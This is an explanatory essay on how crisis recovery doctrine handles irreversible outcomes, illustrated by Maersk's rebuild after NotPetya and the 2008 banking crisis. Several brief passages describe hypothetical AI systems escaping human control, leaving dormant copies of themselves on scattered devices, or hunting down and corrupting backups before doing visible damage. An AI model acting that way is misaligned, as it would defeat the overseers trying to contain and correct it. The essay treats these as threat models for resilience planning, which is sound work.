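# Crisis recovery doctrine and irreversible AI outcomes

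## What crisis doctrine means by recovery, and what irreversible means

Crisis recovery doctrine is the published guidance that governments, companies and emergency services follow after shocks such as cyberattacks, floods and epidemics. Public agencies write most of it, as handbooks, glossaries and planning frameworks, and its outline varies little between fields. Responders first stop the harm from spreading, then remove its source if they can, and finally restore the affected system or community to working order.

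Researchers have begun to apply this doctrine to AI shocks, meaning sudden, large harms that AI systems cause or make possible. Many of these shocks would resemble ordinary computer incidents, and the ordinary advice would fit them. Others could leave behind something that nobody can remove, such as a system that society can no longer switch off, a ruler whom nobody can dislodge, or AI systems that humans no longer control. Whether responders should still aim to contain and restore in those cases depends on what the handbooks mean by "recovery" and on what "irreversible" means, since people use that word in at least three different ways.

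### The response cycle

The best-known version of the cycle comes from computer security. In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which divides incident handling into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Handlers return to detection if they discover more infected machines while cleaning the first ones, and they use the lessons of each incident to prepare for the next.

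In this scheme, containment stops the damage from growing while the team works out a remedy. An administrator may shut a machine down, take it off the network, or disable some of its functions, but these steps don't repair the damage already done. Eradication covers deleting the malicious software, disabling the accounts that the attacker broke into, and closing the weaknesses that let the attacker in. In recovery, administrators return the systems to normal operation, often from clean backups, and confirm that they work.

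Suppose a pipe bursts under a kitchen floor. Closing the stopcock is containment, which stops the water spreading but leaves the pipe broken and the house without water. Replacing the corroded length of pipe is eradication, because the leak will not return when someone reopens the stopcock. If the owners then lay oak boards that match the old ones, they have achieved restoration, a return to the state that existed before the crisis. If they lay tiles instead, and run the new pipe along the wall where a plumber can reach it, they have still achieved recovery, which means an acceptable working state that may differ from the old one. Restoration is therefore one kind of recovery. The loss of the family negatives stored under the sink is irreversible, because no repair to the kitchen will bring them back.

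NIST replaced the 2012 guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). According to the new guide, the old loop suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and teams usually finished response and recovery within a day or two. Incidents now happen often, do far more damage, and frequently take weeks or months to recover from. The new guide therefore treats incident response as part of six standing functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), and organisations pass on lessons as they learn them instead of waiting for recovery to finish. Where a highly sophisticated attacker has hidden the full extent of an intrusion, the guide raises the possibility of replacing the hardware of every compromised machine.

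Disaster management uses similar words on a larger scale. The *National Disaster Recovery Framework* (2024), published by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to help states, tribal nations and towns rebuild, distinguishes restoration from recovery in its glossary. Restoration returns a structure, service or social condition to its "former or normal state of use", while recovery also includes strengthening and revitalising the community. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) keeps an international glossary, which the General Assembly adopted in February 2017. Its entry *Recovery* (2017) defines recovery as the "restoring or improving" of livelihoods, health, assets and systems, with the aim of reducing the risk of future disasters.

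### The end of the emergency

Each of these agencies expects the emergency to end. NIST asked teams to hold a lessons-learned meeting within several days of the end of the incident, which assumes that someone can tell when it ended. Nelson and colleagues allow more time, but they still expect an organisation to declare the end of recovery against set criteria and write an after-action report. FEMA calls the end point "steady state", the condition of normal, continuing operations that a community has before a disaster and again once recovery is complete. UNDRR's *Reconstruction* (2017), the UN glossary's entry on rebuilding, sets the goal as the "full functioning" of a community or society.

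FEMA also describes an earlier turning point, when response gives way to recovery. The signs are that immediate threats to life and property have stabilised and that essential services work again. FEMA calls these services community lifelines and lists eight, including energy, communications, water and health care. It acknowledges that a town may still be rebuilding after one disaster when the next arrives, and may have to start over. But it assumes that each disaster will pass. That assumption suits the hazards FEMA mostly deals with, because floods recede and storms move on regardless of what anyone does.

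The same assumption appears in planning for AI. Chatham House, the London policy institute, advises states to draft agreements now so that they can activate them once an AI crisis hits. Its precedent is a draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a family of greenhouse gases, which was ready for years before governments agreed on it at Kigali in 2016. This is sensible advice for a crisis that governments survive with their powers intact. But the drafts can be used only if states, companies and international bodies can still negotiate with one another and enforce what they agree after the crisis.

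### Recovery without restoration

The agencies do not expect recovery to restore everything to how it was before the disaster. FEMA's *National Disaster Recovery Framework* (2016) defined recovery as more than returning buildings to their previous condition, and the 2024 edition accepts that some communities will consider it a success to relocate, in whole or in part. The North Central Texas Council of Governments (NCTCOG) *Recovery Framework* (2020) gives long-term recovery the aim of a "new normal" for residents, businesses and local government. The UN's slogan is "build back better", which UNDRR's *Build back better* (2017) defines as using the rebuilding phases to make communities more resilient than they were.

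In computer security, restoring a system exactly as it was would usually be a mistake, because it would also restore the weakness that allowed the attack. NIST warns that attackers often return to a target after a successful attack. Its recovery step therefore includes patches, new passwords and tighter network rules, and the restored system is deliberately different from the original.

Recovery is still possible after a loss that nobody can undo, since people who cannot have their old town back may build a good new one. It is harder to settle who decides whether the result is acceptable. FEMA's guiding principle is that recovery works best around goals the community sets for itself, and a "new normal" counts as recovery largely because the people living in it had a say and can change their minds later. Under a ruler whom nobody can remove, the "new normal" would be an arrangement the ruler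 had chosen for everyone else. The UN glossary's definition of "build back better" offers no standard for judging whether a political order has recovered. The definition mentions "societal systems", but an annotation excludes countries' political systems from the meaning of "societal", presumably to reassure governments that the UN was not proposing to change them.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for responding once AI systems have escaped human control, and it offers a more useful standard for recovery. Under this standard, a recovery should be fast and should also preserve continuity of government and humanity's "strategic optionality", the range of futures people can still choose among. A society could therefore restore its electricity, banks and hospitals within a month and still have failed to recover.

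### Grades of irreversibility

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. An attack can cause three kinds of loss. If the victim has a clean backup, the loss is *costly to undo*. Rebuilding takes weeks and a lot of money, but every file comes back. If there is no backup and the attacker keeps the key, undoing the loss is *beyond present means*. Nobody can read the scrambled files today, but the police might seize the key next year or a researcher might find a flaw in the encryption. If the attacker copied the files first, as Nelson and colleagues note ransomware attackers do, and then posted them on the internet, undoing the loss is *beyond any means*, because no later discovery will make strangers forget what they have read or delete every copy they have made.

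Strictly speaking, a loss is irreversible only if the affected people will never have the means to undo it, and of the three losses only the published files qualify. People often call the other two, which are expensive to undo, irreversible as well, and this may lead them to give up on something they could have had back. Calling a permanent loss "costly" is also harmful, because it suggests that a large enough budget could reverse it.

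NIST's 2012 guide sorts incidents by the effort that recovery will take. "Regular" incidents take a predictable time with existing resources, and "supplemented" ones take a predictable time with extra resources. "Extended" incidents take an unpredictable time and need outside help. The fourth category is "not recoverable", and the guide's example is sensitive data that has been posted publicly. For such cases, NIST advised against spending scarce resources on a drawn-out response unless the work would prevent a similar incident. It recommended that a more senior team plan against future breaches and alert the people whose data the attacker exposed.

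This is good advice for an organisation that survives its leak, because it keeps its staff and budget and can apply the lesson when it faces another incident. An organisation that permanently lost its existence or its freedom to act would have no such opportunity. The scale also has no category for losses beyond present means. The nearest category, "extended", relies on outside help, which would not be available if a shock reached every country at once.

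Distinguishing what is beyond present means from what is beyond any means requires a forecast of what people will be able to do later. That forecast can be too pessimistic, as when someone breaks an encryption scheme that everybody had trusted. It can also be too optimistic, because people can lose means they now have, as when the engineers who ran an old system retire, its spare parts run out, or the courts that might have removed a ruler lose their judges. Something that is difficult but possible to reverse in its first year may be impossible to reverse by its tenth. This process is called *entrenchment* when the existing position of a system or actor makes it progressively harder to remove. *Lock-in* is entrenchment that lasts indefinitely because nobody retains the means to end it.

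### What an AI shock might leave in place

Three lasting outcomes are at issue. An *entrenched system* is one that people rely on so heavily that they cannot switch it off without losing services they need. An *entrenched actor* is a ruler, government, company or faction that has used a crisis, or the AI systems it controls, to make itself very hard to remove. The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines the third outcome, *loss of control*, as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

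Because of the word "anyone's", the definition does not cover a dictator whose AI systems obey every order, since somebody is still in control. For the dictator's subjects, the result might be as permanent as a loss of control and about as bad, so the entrenched actor needs separate treatment.

The definition also covers both outcomes that are extremely costly to reverse and outcomes that are impossible to reverse. Gruetzemacher, who adopts it, plans responses to the first kind and prevention of the second. He adds that the impossible cases would all last indefinitely but would differ in severity. Not all would end in extinction or catastrophe, though he expects most to leave a future worse than people would have chosen. He acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and that other response frameworks use broader ones.

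The boundary between an entrenched system and lost control is blurry. One of Gruetzemacher's routes to lost control involves no hostile machine. People depend on AI systems for so long that they lose survival skills or control of infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. Each step could look like ordinary convenience, and people might never declare an incident.

### Five conditions for restoration

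NIST's and FEMA's advice seems to assume that five conditions must hold for restoration to succeed. Neither agency lists them in one place, so this list is an inference and has no official standing.

1. *A reference state survives.* This is a copy, an institution or a body of skill from which people can rebuild normal operation. NIST tells response teams to keep clean images of their operating systems and applications, along with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether anyone has altered a file. Nelson and colleagues add that teams should inspect a backup for signs of compromise before they use it, since a copy from after the break-in may bring the intruder back. For a town, the reference state includes the people who remember how the waterworks ran.

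2. *Somebody can remove the source.* NIST has handlers repeat detection, containment and eradication every time another infected machine turns up. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search may let an incident continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is watching. Gruetzemacher applies the point to AI: if responders lift containment before they have neutralised the threat, they are back where they began, and a hostile system might have left dormant copies of itself on scattered devices. Laws that would let a government order the shutdown of an AI model depend on this condition too.

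3. *The responder does not depend on the damaged system.* NIST wants several separate channels of communication, down to paper notices and meetings in person, and at least two computers for each incident handler, so that the machine which touches the infection is not the one that carries the email. Outside help can fail in the same way as the victim. Service providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, as Nelson and colleagues point out, so an intruder who compromises the provider may reach the customers as well. FEMA's framework, for its part, presupposes a federal government that the disaster has left standing.

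4. *There is enough time.* Containment has to hold until a remedy is ready, and remedies now often take weeks or months. Gruetzemacher thinks that some losses of control could outrun human decision-making altogether. A slow harm can use up the time just as thoroughly, because the backup ages and the skilled people leave while nobody has yet noticed that anything is wrong.

5. *Responders can undo the response.* NIST asks planners to consider in advance how long a containment measure will last, and its examples run from an emergency workaround that comes out after four hours to a permanent fix. It also describes containment that backfires. A compromised computer sends a regular signal to another machine; the handler disconnects it from the network; the signal fails, and the malicious program responds by overwriting or encrypting everything on the disk. Larger measures carry a similar risk.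 After a severe AI incident, Gruetzemacher expects societies to have to recover from the containment as well as from the incident.

Restoration needs all five conditions, except that the second applies only where the source would otherwise persist, since NIST notes that some incidents require no separate eradication. Recovery needs less. A household with no matching boards can still have a sound floor, and a country that has lost its old institutions may be able to build acceptable new ones. A good condition can still be possible when a missing reference state rules out a return to the old one. A source that nobody can remove is more serious, because it will keep damaging whatever people build next.

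### A calculation over 50 years

A short calculation shows why the permanent cases deserve separate attention even if they are rare. Suppose that a society has a 10% chance of a serious crisis in any given year and that 5% of crises turn out to be permanent. Both numbers are illustrative. Suppose also that they stay constant and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of a permanent crisis in any one year is then

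0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half of one percent.

The chance of going 50 years without a permanent crisis is 0.995 raised to the 50th power, or about 0.78. That leaves about a 22% chance that one occurs.

The society can expect roughly five crises in the period, nearly all of them recoverable. If each recoverable crisis brings six months of disruption, the total is about 2.4 years. Better planning that cuts the six months to one would reduce the total to about 0.4 years, which is a large gain. But the 22% chance of a permanent crisis would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how quickly the society recovers from the other 95% of crises. Halving either the number of crises or the share that are permanent would lower it to about 12%.

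Real crises are less separable than this calculation assumes. A society still rebuilding from one shock, as in the situation FEMA describes, may face the next with depleted reserves and tired responders, so slow recovery could raise the share of crises that become permanent. Some preparations also serve both purposes. A verified backup in a safe place shortens an ordinary recovery, and it may turn an otherwise permanent loss into an expensive but recoverable one. The calculation is a reason not to measure safety by the time taken to return to normal, but it is not a reason to neglect recovery planning.

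Past recoveries are also a poor guide to whether the next crisis will be permanent. If 5% of crises are permanent, the chance that ten in a row are all recoverable is about 60%. A government could recover from every crisis for a century, improve its procedures after each one as NIST recommends, and still have learned very little about the risk of a permanent one.

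## Maersk after the NotPetya attack of 2017: rebuilding from a surviving copy

On 27 June 2017 A.P. Moller-Maersk, the Danish owner of the world's largest container shipping line, lost nearly all of its computer network to the NotPetya malware. Its main applications were running again within about two weeks, but full recovery took longer. The case suits the doctrine of containment and restoration unusually well because the damage was sudden and visible, and the malware did nothing further once it had run. Even so, the recovery drew on a server that had escaped infection only because its office had no electricity.

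### How the network went down

NotPetya displayed a ransom demand but was designed to destroy. According to Columbia University's *NotPetya* (2021), it was a Russian attack on Ukraine and associated businesses. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a program for filing Ukrainian taxes, so it also reached foreign companies that only had an office in Ukraine.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) sets out the timeline. Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the update to a server on 22 June. On 26 June an administrator logged on to that server, which let the malware harvest the administrator's credentials. When NotPetya activated the next day, it spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected machines within about an hour.

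Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, later said that one login mattered so much because it belonged to a domain administrator with rights across the whole network. Maersk had installed the patch against EternalBlue, a leaked US hacking tool that NotPetya used to spread, but the patch could not stop malware that had a valid password. Banks guessed that the malware would have reached 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if nobody had held standing administrator rights, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*.

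Maersk contained the attack too late to save much. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours, and only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

Idaho National Laboratory calls the encryption irreversible, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that even the attackers might be unable to decrypt a victim's files. Yet Banks recalled that Microsoft broke it, one machine at a time. The damage to at least some machines could therefore be undone, but only slowly. With tens of thousands of machines affected, Maersk wiped everything and started again, which Banks thought saved eight to ten days.

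### Why 150 copies failed together

Maersk copied its data every few days and stored the copies offline at various sites, according to *Cyberattack*, a business-school teaching case (Wesley, Dau and Roth, 2019). But it had no offline copy of its Active Directory, the Microsoft service that records who may use a network and what each person may open. Without the directory, staff could not have reached even the data that survived.

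Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, servers that each held a copy of the directory, and technicians could rebuild any one of them from the others. This protects against faults that strike machines separately. If each controller had an even chance of failing, independently of the rest, the chance of losing all 150 would be 0.5 to the power of 150, or less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. But the controllers all ran Windows, they were all connected, and a single stolen login worked across them, so anything that could destroy one could destroy the others, and 150 copies gave little more protection than one.

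The only surviving copy was in Lagos, where a 48-hour power cut had taken the local controller offline. Wesley and colleagues place it in Ghana, and say a Ghanaian employee handed the drive to a colleague in Nigeria because nobody in the Ghana office had a visa for Britain. Lagos is more likely, because two Maersk executives have named it, while Wesley and colleagues worked only from published sources. In both versions, staff removed the hard drive and somebody carried it to Europe by air. Wesley and colleagues explain that sending the contents over the internet would have taken days and might have infected the last good copy.

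How lucky Maersk was depends on how often its offices lost power. The outage rates here are invented for illustration. If each of 150 offices lost power for about nine hours a year, at unrelated times, the chance that at least one had no power at a given moment would be about 14%. If each lost power for three and a half days a year, it would be about 76%. Maersk's least reliable electricity supplies were protecting it, and fitting generators everywhere would have removed that protection unless someone also kept a copy offline.

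People at Maersk disagree about whether the company could have recovered without the Lagos drive. Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* reports that Andy Powell, who became head of information security in 2018, called the drive the only reason the company could recover. Banks estimated that it saved up to four weeks. Banks ran the recovery and Powell arrived a year later, so Banks's version deserves more weight. It is also more plausible, because the directory described employees and machines that still existed, so people could presumably have recreated it entry by entry.

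### The rebuild, and how long it took

Banks described the recovery in a 2019 talk, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. In the first three days his team investigated the malware with the consultancy Deloitte, designed a new and stronger Windows installation, and retrieved the directory copy. By the ninth day they had rebuilt the directory and 2,000 laptops. Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people, and Maersk trained its sales and support staff to set up PCs. A plan to send the new installation on USB sticks failed at first because no shop had enough. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte then sent the files over their own networks to their local offices, where staff copied them onto sticks.

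The usual summary of the recovery comes from Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. The number of machines is about right, since Banks counted 49,000 laptops and 3,500 of 6,200 servers destroyed. The ten-day figure is harder to believe. It fits the directory, which took nine days by Powell's account in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, but Banks's team still had most of the laptops to rebuild at that point.

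| What worked again | Time after the attack | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | 9 days | Dark Reading |
| Global applications | 13 days | Idaho National Laboratory |
| All laptops | 4 weeks | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Online price quotes | 4 weeks | Wesley and colleagues |
| The whole business | 3 months | Infosecurity Magazine |

The best figure for Maersk's loss is the $250–300 million in its 2017 annual report, quoted in FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. The company had forecast $200–300 million in August 2017. Later figures are higher and inconsistent. In 2019, Banks cited $350 million in lost revenue, and in 2025, $700 million excluding lost revenue. Idaho National Laboratory treated the $350 million as the total loss, including $30 million spent on recovery.

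Maersk recovered in the strict sense, since it restored the old directory but deliberately put a different installation on its machines. It also added software that disconnects any device behaving suspiciously. Banks said that malware related to NotPetya later infected an employee's computer in Russia but spread no further.

### Trading by hand

Customers normally placed 90% of their orders through Maersk's online system. Seventeen port terminals had trouble with their cranes or gates, and in New Jersey more than 800 trucks queued for over a mile outside a terminal that could not admit them. The company's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed until 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). The ships were mostly disconnected from the network when NotPetya struck, and they kept sailing.

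Employees coordinated through WhatsApp on their own phones, labelled packages with sticky notes and tracked them in spreadsheets. Ti Insight reported Snabe as saying that volume fell by only 20% and that staff handled the other 80% manually. Banks claimed that 95% of containers still arrived on time. Port authorities had let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the papers afterwards, which he attributed to the company's openness about the attack.

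These percentages come from executives describing their own company's response, and Powell's account is less positive. He says that Maersk could not tell what was in its containers while the directory was down, and that one European retailer risked running out of clothes to sell.

### What Maersk had planned for

Maersk had prepared some of what the five conditions for restoration require. It had deliberately kept offline backups of its data, although the catalogue of those backups was on an infected server. It also had manual procedures on its ships and at Maersk Tankers, where one manager told Riviera that staff had rehearsed a single set of instructions for any kind of attack. But the directory survived by luck. The mainframes, the Linux machines and the main storage network probably did too, since NotPetya attacked Windows and nothing suggests that Maersk had mixed its systems with such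 an attack in mind.

NotPetya was easy to remove compared with other serious intrusions, because nobody was directing it inside Maersk's network. To remove it, Maersk only had to wipe the machines and close the routes it had used to get in. An attacker who still had access could have waited for the Lagos drive to come online and destroyed that too, and an AI system with copies of itself elsewhere could do the same.

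Maersk had to improvise ways to work without its damaged network. Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper, and he has admitted that the company had no plan for losing all its computing at once. Outside help was available because NotPetya, though it spread widely, left Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte able to work. Maersk had time to recover largely because port authorities were willing to wait for their paperwork. To undo its emergency measures, Maersk only had to reconnect what it had unplugged and file the customs forms late.

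### Recovery-time and recovery-point targets

Organisations usually plan for such losses by setting two targets. A *recovery-time target* is the longest a service may stay down. A *recovery-point target* is the longest acceptable gap between the last usable copy of the data and the failure, since work done in that gap is lost. If a system fails at noon on Tuesday, the last good copy dates from noon on Sunday, and work resumes at noon on Friday, the recovery time is three days and the recovery point is two days.

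Powell judged the nine days Maersk took to restore the directory far too slow and suggested aiming for 24 hours, because little else can be repaired until the directory works. But a 24-hour target would have been meaningless on the morning of 27 June, when, as far as anyone in the company knew, there was no directory left to restore. Recovery point and recovery time targets apply only if a reference state exists. The recovery point is the age of a copy, so it is undefined without one. The recovery time is mostly the time needed to find, check and load that copy. Without a copy, an organisation has to rebuild from nothing, and the relevant question is how long that would take.

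The copy must also be clean, as Nelson and colleagues warn, and the newest clean copy may be older than the interval between backups. The infected update sat on Maersk's server for five days before it activated. If a company backs up such a server every three days, its newest clean copy is between five and eight days old when the malware activates. If an intruder stays hidden for longer than the company keeps its backups, no clean copy remains, even though every backup ran on time.

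### What no backup can restore

Backups can restore data an organisation has lost, but they can't take back data that someone else has copied. In September 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps personnel records for the federal government, announced that intruders had copied the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people, up from its earlier estimate of 1.1 million. The fingerprints were part of a larger theft of background-investigation files on 21.5 million people, including details of their relatives, debts and foreign contacts.

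The agency still had its own copies, so it had suffered no loss by either recovery target. But stolen fingerprints cannot be replaced the way a leaked password can. The agency said at the time that there were few ways to misuse the prints, but that this could change as technology developed. Maersk's position improved with every laptop it rebuilt, whereas the people in these files may be worse off in ten years than on the day of the theft. The government's only remaining remedy is to make the stolen prints less useful, for instance by never accepting a fingerprint alone as proof of identity.

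Maersk may have lost secrets as well. Its chief executive, Søren Skou, said no data had gone to third parties, according to FreightWaves' *Despite cyber setback, sunshine on horizon*. Wesley and colleagues point out that the attackers had access to compromised networks for weeks or months beforehand, and that NotPetya then destroyed drives that might have held evidence of any theft. Theft seems unlikely because Maersk was not the target, but without that evidence it cannot be ruled out. Anything that employees had stored only on their own PCs, from customer contacts to family photographs, was permanently lost.

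### What an AI shock would have to leave untouched

A rebuild like Maersk's would work after an AI shock only if clean copies survived somewhere the attacking system could not reach or had not yet altered. Maersk's copy survived because of a power cut, which a recovery plan cannot rely on. An AI system directing an intrusion could search for backups before doing any visible damage, or wait until the clean ones expired. A disconnected drive that somebody has tested and kept for years is much harder to corrupt.

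Recovering from a surviving copy would also require working hardware. Maersk's staff brought laptops back by reinstalling them from USB sticks, so many of the machines reported as "destroyed" must have been physically sound. A shock that ruined the machines, or the power equipment behind them, would leave companies waiting for replacements from factories that also run on computers. Even with sound machines, Maersk's recovery exhausted the local supply of USB sticks and took 10,000 outside workers. If thousands of companies had needed the same help in the same week, most would have had to wait.

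Finally, people would have to be able to do the work by hand. Maersk's staff could move most of its cargo without computers partly because much of the shipping business was still on paper. Wesley and colleagues note that the underlying processes had barely changed in decades. Snabe planned to digitise them. A company that had completed that change, or had left the work to AI systems for so long that its staff forgot how to do it, would have had much less to fall back on.

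## The banking crisis of 2008: collapse averted, lost output not regained

In the autumn of 2008, governments and central banks stopped a worldwide banking panic. Most banks stayed open, payments kept moving, and growth returned. But unlike Maersk, which ended up with a better network than the one it lost, most economies were still producing less ten years later than they would have on their pre-crisis path.

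### How fear can ruin a sound bank

Banks use short-term borrowing to fund long-term loans. Imagine a bank that has lent out $100 million in mortgages. Depositors and short-term lenders provided $92 million, and the other $8 million is the shareholders' own money, called the bank's *capital*. Some of the lenders panic and withdraw $20 million. The bank cannot call in its mortgages early, so it sells some of them, and because other banks are selling too, it gets only 80 cents on the dollar. It must sell $25 million of mortgages to raise $20 million, which reduces its capital from $8 million to $3 million. A second withdrawal of the same size leaves the bank with $50 million of mortgages and $52 million of debts. It is now insolvent, even though no borrower has missed a payment. The lenders who withdrew first were right to do so, which gives lenders at other banks a reason to withdraw early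 too.

The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008 set off runs like this across the financial system. Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2018), reviewing the crisis ten years later for the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, describe distressed sales, withdrawals from banks and money market funds, and frozen credit.

### How the authorities stopped the run

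The US authorities first rescued firms one at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis*, the September panic convinced them they had to support the whole system.

*Central-bank lending* supplies cash. The central bank lends the imaginary bank the $20 million it needs and takes mortgages as security. The bank then doesn't have to sell assets at a loss, so its capital stays at $8 million.

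*Guarantees* remove the reason to run. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, guaranteed certain new bank debt and gave unlimited insurance to certain accounts that paid no interest. A 1991 law barred it from protecting uninsured creditors except when the whole financial system was under threat, and the FDIC used that exception, according to its *Crisis and Response*. Banks belonged to both schemes unless they opted out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). That default probably helped, because if only weak banks had joined, lenders would have known which ones to avoid.

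*Recapitalisation* covers real losses. If borrowers will never repay $6 million of the mortgages, the bank's capital drops to $2 million. A central-bank loan doesn't restore it, because the bank has to pay the loan back. If the government buys $6 million of new shares, capital returns to $8 million. Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program in October 2008, and the wider response included putting capital directly into financial firms.

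Governments also had to keep pace with one another, because measures that calmed panic in one country could have worsened it in another. According to the FDIC, the US Treasury later argued that if the United States had not matched Europe's measures, investors might have moved their money to wherever protection looked strongest.

At their peak, the FDIC's two guarantee schemes covered about $350 billion of bank debt and $800 billion in accounts. Davison (2019) reports in *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* that the fees exceeded the losses. When people trust a guarantee, few of them ever need to claim on it, so it costs little to provide. Chen and colleagues found that, across countries, guarantees and capital injections were associated with smaller output losses later.

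The rescue contained the crisis before all the bad mortgages had been dealt with. It worked because fear was causing much of the damage, and a credible promise can remove fear. But a promise would not stop an AI system from copying itself between machines.

Containment also moved some of the danger from banks to governments. In parts of the euro area, bank bailouts and guarantees badly weakened public finances. Countries caught in the debt crisis of 2010–12 then had to cut their deficits when they would otherwise have spent more to support their economies.

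### Growth can resume without catching up

Suppose an economy grows 2% a year. A crisis cuts its output by 8%, and from the next year it grows 2% a year again.

| Years after the crisis | Output on the old path | Actual output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 8% |
| 5 | 110.4 | 101.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 121.9 | 112.1 | 8% |
| 20 | 148.6 | 136.7 | 8% |

Growth is back to normal after one year, but output never returns to its old path. In absolute terms, the gap widens from 8 to about 12 after 20 years. Output does pass its old level of 100 a little after the fourth year, and a finance minister could then announce that the economy had recovered. The shortfalls of the first ten years add up to about 88, or nearly a full year of pre-crisis output. To rejoin the old path within ten years, the economy would have to grow at about 2.9% a year instead of 2%.

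Even regaining the earlier level of income per head is slow after a banking crisis. Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, studied 100 banking crises and found that it took about eight years on average, with a median of six and a half.

### What Cerra and Saxena found

The evidence that economies tend not to rejoin the old path appeared six months before Lehman failed. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, used data from 190 countries to ask what happens to output after financial and political crises. Their method relates a country's growth in one year to its growth in earlier years and to whether it has recently had a crisis:

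growth(t) = a + b₁ × growth(t−1) + … + d₀ × crisis(t) + d₁ × crisis(t−1) + … + error

The term a is the country's own baseline, and crisis(t) equals 1 in a year when a crisis begins and 0 otherwise. The d terms measure how much a crisis adds to or takes from growth in its first year, its second year and so on. The b terms measure how far one year's growth carries over into the next. The lasting effect on the level of output is

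(d₀ + d₁ + …) ÷ (1 − b₁ − b₂ − …)

As an invented example, suppose a crisis takes 4 points off growth in its first year and 2 points in its second, and a fifth of any change in growth carries over to the next year. The lasting loss is 6 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5%. If a rebound then added a total of 6 points to growth in later years, again before carryover, the lasting loss would be zero. The method therefore allows for a full rebound, but Cerra and Saxena found no significant rebound after financial crises.

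Later summaries of the 2008 paper disagree about the size of the loss. *Booms, Crises, and Recoveries* (Cerra and Saxena, 2017) puts the paper's estimate for a banking crisis at about 10% of output. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects in Times of Crises* (Cerra, Hakamada and colleagues, 2025) extends the data to 193 countries and to 2019, estimates a loss of 7.5%, and describes that as matching the 2008 paper.

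Teulings and Zubanov (2010) criticized this method in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, showing that small errors in specifying such an equation can distort the long-run estimate. They instead estimated the loss separately for each year after a crisis. They still found an average loss of up to 9%, with no recovery within seven years and only weak, statistically insignificant signs of one after that. Equitable Growth's *Are recoveries from financial crises always slow?* reports that Berkeley economists Christina and David Romer found a smaller loss of 3–4% after a moderate crisis. That loss was also long-lasting, though it varied widely between countries.

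Few forecasters in 2009 expected output to stay below its old trend. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers predicted that it would be back on trend in 2011, reasoning that rebounds follow recessions. The economist Greg Mankiw doubted it. Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman replied that with so many workers and so much capacity idle, the economy had room to grow fast. Cerra and Saxena, who recount the exchange in their 2017 paper, show that US output was still well below the old trend in 2014.

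### The world economy ten years on

Chen and colleagues compared each country's average output in 2015–17 with the level it would have reached on its pre-2009 trend. By their count, 24 countries had a banking crisis in 2007–08, and about 85% of them (about 20) were still below trend. About 60% of the countries without a banking crisis were also below trend, possibly because their trading partners were buying less.

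The 2025 update by Cerra and colleagues gives similar shares, 90% and 65%, although it measures the shortfall in the same years, 2015–17. It also finds larger lasting losses in advanced economies (12%) than in emerging ones (7%). *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) likewise found that rich countries lost more output, and that they used guarantees more. The guarantees probably didn't cause the extra loss, since Chen and colleagues found that guarantees were associated with smaller losses. But a government's ability to contain a panic evidently doesn't ensure that its economy regains the lost output.

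A fall in investment is the most likely reason the lost output was not regained. Firms that cannot borrow, or that expect weak sales, put off buying equipment. With fewer and older machines, they adopt new technology more slowly and each worker produces less. When credit returns, firms start buying again from a lower base, but they do not make up for the purchases they skipped. Across countries, Cerra and colleagues associate about half of the lasting fall in productivity after 2008 with the drop in investment in the first years of the crisis. By 2017, according to Chen and colleagues, investment was on average about 25% below its old trend.

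### Whether the boom inflated the trend

The pre-crisis trend may be too high a benchmark for recovery. Easy credit had pushed output in many countries above what they could sustain, so a trend line fitted to those years will be too high. If the boom accounted for 3 of the 100 units in the example, sustainable output was 97 and the true loss was about 5%. If the sustainable growth rate was 1.5%, the 2% trend line would be 5% too high after ten years even without a crisis. Cerra and Saxena themselves found strong evidence of over-optimism about growth before financial crises.

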